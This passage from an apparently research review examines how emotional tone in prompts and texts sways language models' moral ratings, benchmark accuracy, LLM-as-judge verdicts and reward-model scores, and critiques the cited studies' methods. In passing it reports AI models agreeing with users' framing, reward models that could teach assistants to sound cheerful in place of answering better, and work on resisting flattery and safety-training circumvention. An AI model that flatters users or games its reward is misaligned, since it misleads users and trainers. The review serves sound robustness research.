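The table reports shifts for the forum situations and reversals for the claims. Qwen-3-8B had both of the largest shifts, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest reversal rate. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were affected far less. Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible. The table as a whole fits that conclusion, although GPT-OSS-20B produced about four times as many reversals as Qwen-3-30B.

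A changed rating is not always a mistake here. Remorse raised acceptability ratings despite being a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them. A person who feels remorse recognises that they may have done wrong, which many people would count in their favour. The emotion is then relevant to the judgement, so the correct rating may change with it.

Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the situations. The raters' average was 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang take this as evidence that people do not share the models' systematic shifts. However, one person's average fell by 0.26 with negative emotions and another's rose by 0.85, so four people are too few to establish how people generally respond. The average human shifts, 0.20 and 0.25, are also about as large as GPT-5.1's, although the direction differs for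 negative emotions.

### Emotion in the request

An emotional user may affect a model differently from an emotional text it has to judge. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before benchmark questions, which they left unchanged. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, general reasoning, reading, common sense and social situations.

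Accuracy mostly changed very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each of the six emotions changed the three models' accuracy by less than half a point. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, lost up to 1.8 points. The effects varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's intentions and reactions, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt there. In a smaller test on 219 medical questions, Qwen3-14B was about as accurate with sentences by human writers as with sentences by GPT-4o.

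Zhao and colleagues also paraphrased the GSM8K problems in emotional language, which lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. They did not test a neutral paraphrase, so the rewording may have caused the drop rather than the emotion. All four models did worst on the "surprise" paraphrases, by at least three points, possibly because those paraphrases garbled some of the problems.

Like macro F1 on rewritten news, accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. This gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion for every question, so some of the remaining variation is probably not random.

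Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, reports a stronger effect in the March 2025 version of GPT-4. He wrote three versions of each of 52 questions and collected one answer to each version. GPT-4 then rated its own answers as positive, neutral or negative. Half the answers to positive questions were positive, compared with 15% of answers to neutral ones.

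The study provides little evidence about sentiment, though, because the wording of its questions also suggests an answer. One question presents the claim that coffee improves concentration as obvious in its positive version and dubious in its negative version. The rating measured whether GPT-4's answer affirmed the claim, so the result may show that GPT-4 agrees with its users.

Bardol's main finding, that GPT-4 answers negative questions with unusual positivity, also depends on inconsistent figures. His table implies 6 negative and 18 positive answers to the 52 negative questions, but his text gives 14 negative answers. Totals elsewhere in the paper fit 14 negative and 10 positive. If those are correct, GPT-4 gave negative answers to negative questions more than twice as often as to neutral ones, which would give little support to his finding.

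### Models that grade answers

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to score answers or choose the better of two. *BiasScope* (2026) defines sentiment bias in such a judge as a systematic preference for answers with positive or negative emotion over neutral answers that may be more accurate.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found a strong reaction in the opposite direction. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and seven ordinary language models used as judges. Most typed decision models are language models fine-tuned for this purpose, so they closely resemble the classifiers in the earlier sections.

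The sentiment test used 150 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the emotional answer was the better one, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Sentiment biased all eight decision models, and did so more strongly than anything else in the study.

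Five of the judges were general models from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. They reacted to sentiment at least as strongly as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, although, unlike those models, they barely reacted to the order of the answers.

It is unclear how much of this is due to tone. The two answers differed in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. One rewrite, for example, adds a lament about "the cruelty of reality" to a comparison of two decimals, and a judge that prefers the plainer answer may be right. The instructions asked the judges to consider helpfulness, among other criteria, and to ignore the answers' order and length, but did not ask them to ignore tone. Differences between prompts also explained 90% of the variation in whether the ordinary models changed their verdicts, so some rewrites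 misled almost every judge and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone, and did not have people check them again.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report, based on human checks, that their rewrites did not change the answers' quality. The judge models scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. On 4,500 questions, negative sentiment lowered the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave by only 0.07 points, while a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered it by 1.56. The positive rewrites seem to have added scholarly wording instead of emotion, so they do not test positive sentiment.

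The two studies differ in their models, their scoring and the strength of their rewrites, so the human check may not explain the gap. But Llama-3.1-8B was among the more easily biased judges that Xu and colleagues tested and among the most sensitive models in the moral-judgment study. Tone barely affected it here, which suggests that a model's size alone does not determine its sensitivity to tone.

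### What could reconcile the results

A rule such as "refuse if the score is below 680" lets the model reach the answer without considering tone. Chun and Elkins also tested a few cases with vaguer criteria. In one, the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The confidence interval, −1.5 to +17.9, includes zero, but the result is consistent with the larger shifts in moral judgment.

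Telling a model to ignore tone is different from giving it a decisive rule, because the model still has to work out the answer from the text. This may be why a warning about sentiment removed so little of the bias in stance detection. None of these studies tested this directly by giving the same models the same emotional texts with and without a decisive rule.

Model size probably matters more when the rule leaves room for interpretation. Llama-3-8B showed no average shift in the nine original cases. In a later set of immigration cases, where some stories could suggest a legal exception, its approval rate rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.8 for all eight models together. But the judges from 2026 still reacted to emotional answers, so greater capability does not fully solve the problem.

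Where the emotion appears in a text may matter too. A model can skip an angry sentence before a mathematics problem and still read the whole problem, but it can't skip the tone of an article when that tone comes from word choice throughout. Chun and Elkins kept their stories in a separate field even in the hardest version, so their results do not cover this kind of text.

Fake-news detection has both difficulties, because no simple threshold separates true articles from false ones and tone is present throughout the text the model has to judge. The results on loans and triage are therefore weak evidence that a current model would withstand the AdSent attacks without special training. None of these studies tested models on news, so the size of the problem in the newest models is unknown.

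### Invariance training for reward models and assistants

Sentiment can also affect the training of language models. If a reward model prefers a cheerful tone, an assistant trained on its scores can learn to sound cheerful instead of answering better. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, sentiment was one of four cues that often moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its choice. Counting changed choices would miss these shifts, which would still matter if a developer used the probability as a reward. RATE can estimate the average effect of tone on a reward model's scores, but it does not remove that effect.

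*Beyond Reward Hacking*, which adapted the MMD penalty to reward models, offers one way to remove such an effect. Its experiments covered answer length, agreement with the user, discrimination, and misleading links between concepts and labels. None treated sentiment as the nuisance attribute, so they do not show whether the penalty would make a reward model ignore tone.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a method for training assistants to answer consistently. The assistant first answers a plain prompt, then is trained to give the same answer when the prompt also contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. A second version trains the model to match its internal activations across the two prompts instead of its words. The experiments covered flattery of the user and attempts to get around safety training, but did not test sentiment.

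This method would be easy to adapt to emotional requests like those of Zhao and colleagues, because a developer can add or delete the emotional sentence without changing the question. Adapting it to tone within an article would require rewriting the text without changing the facts.

A developer would have to leave out prompts where the emotion should affect the reply, much as Demir and colleagues did with race and gender. Someone panicking about chest pain may need a different answer from someone who asks about it out of curiosity.
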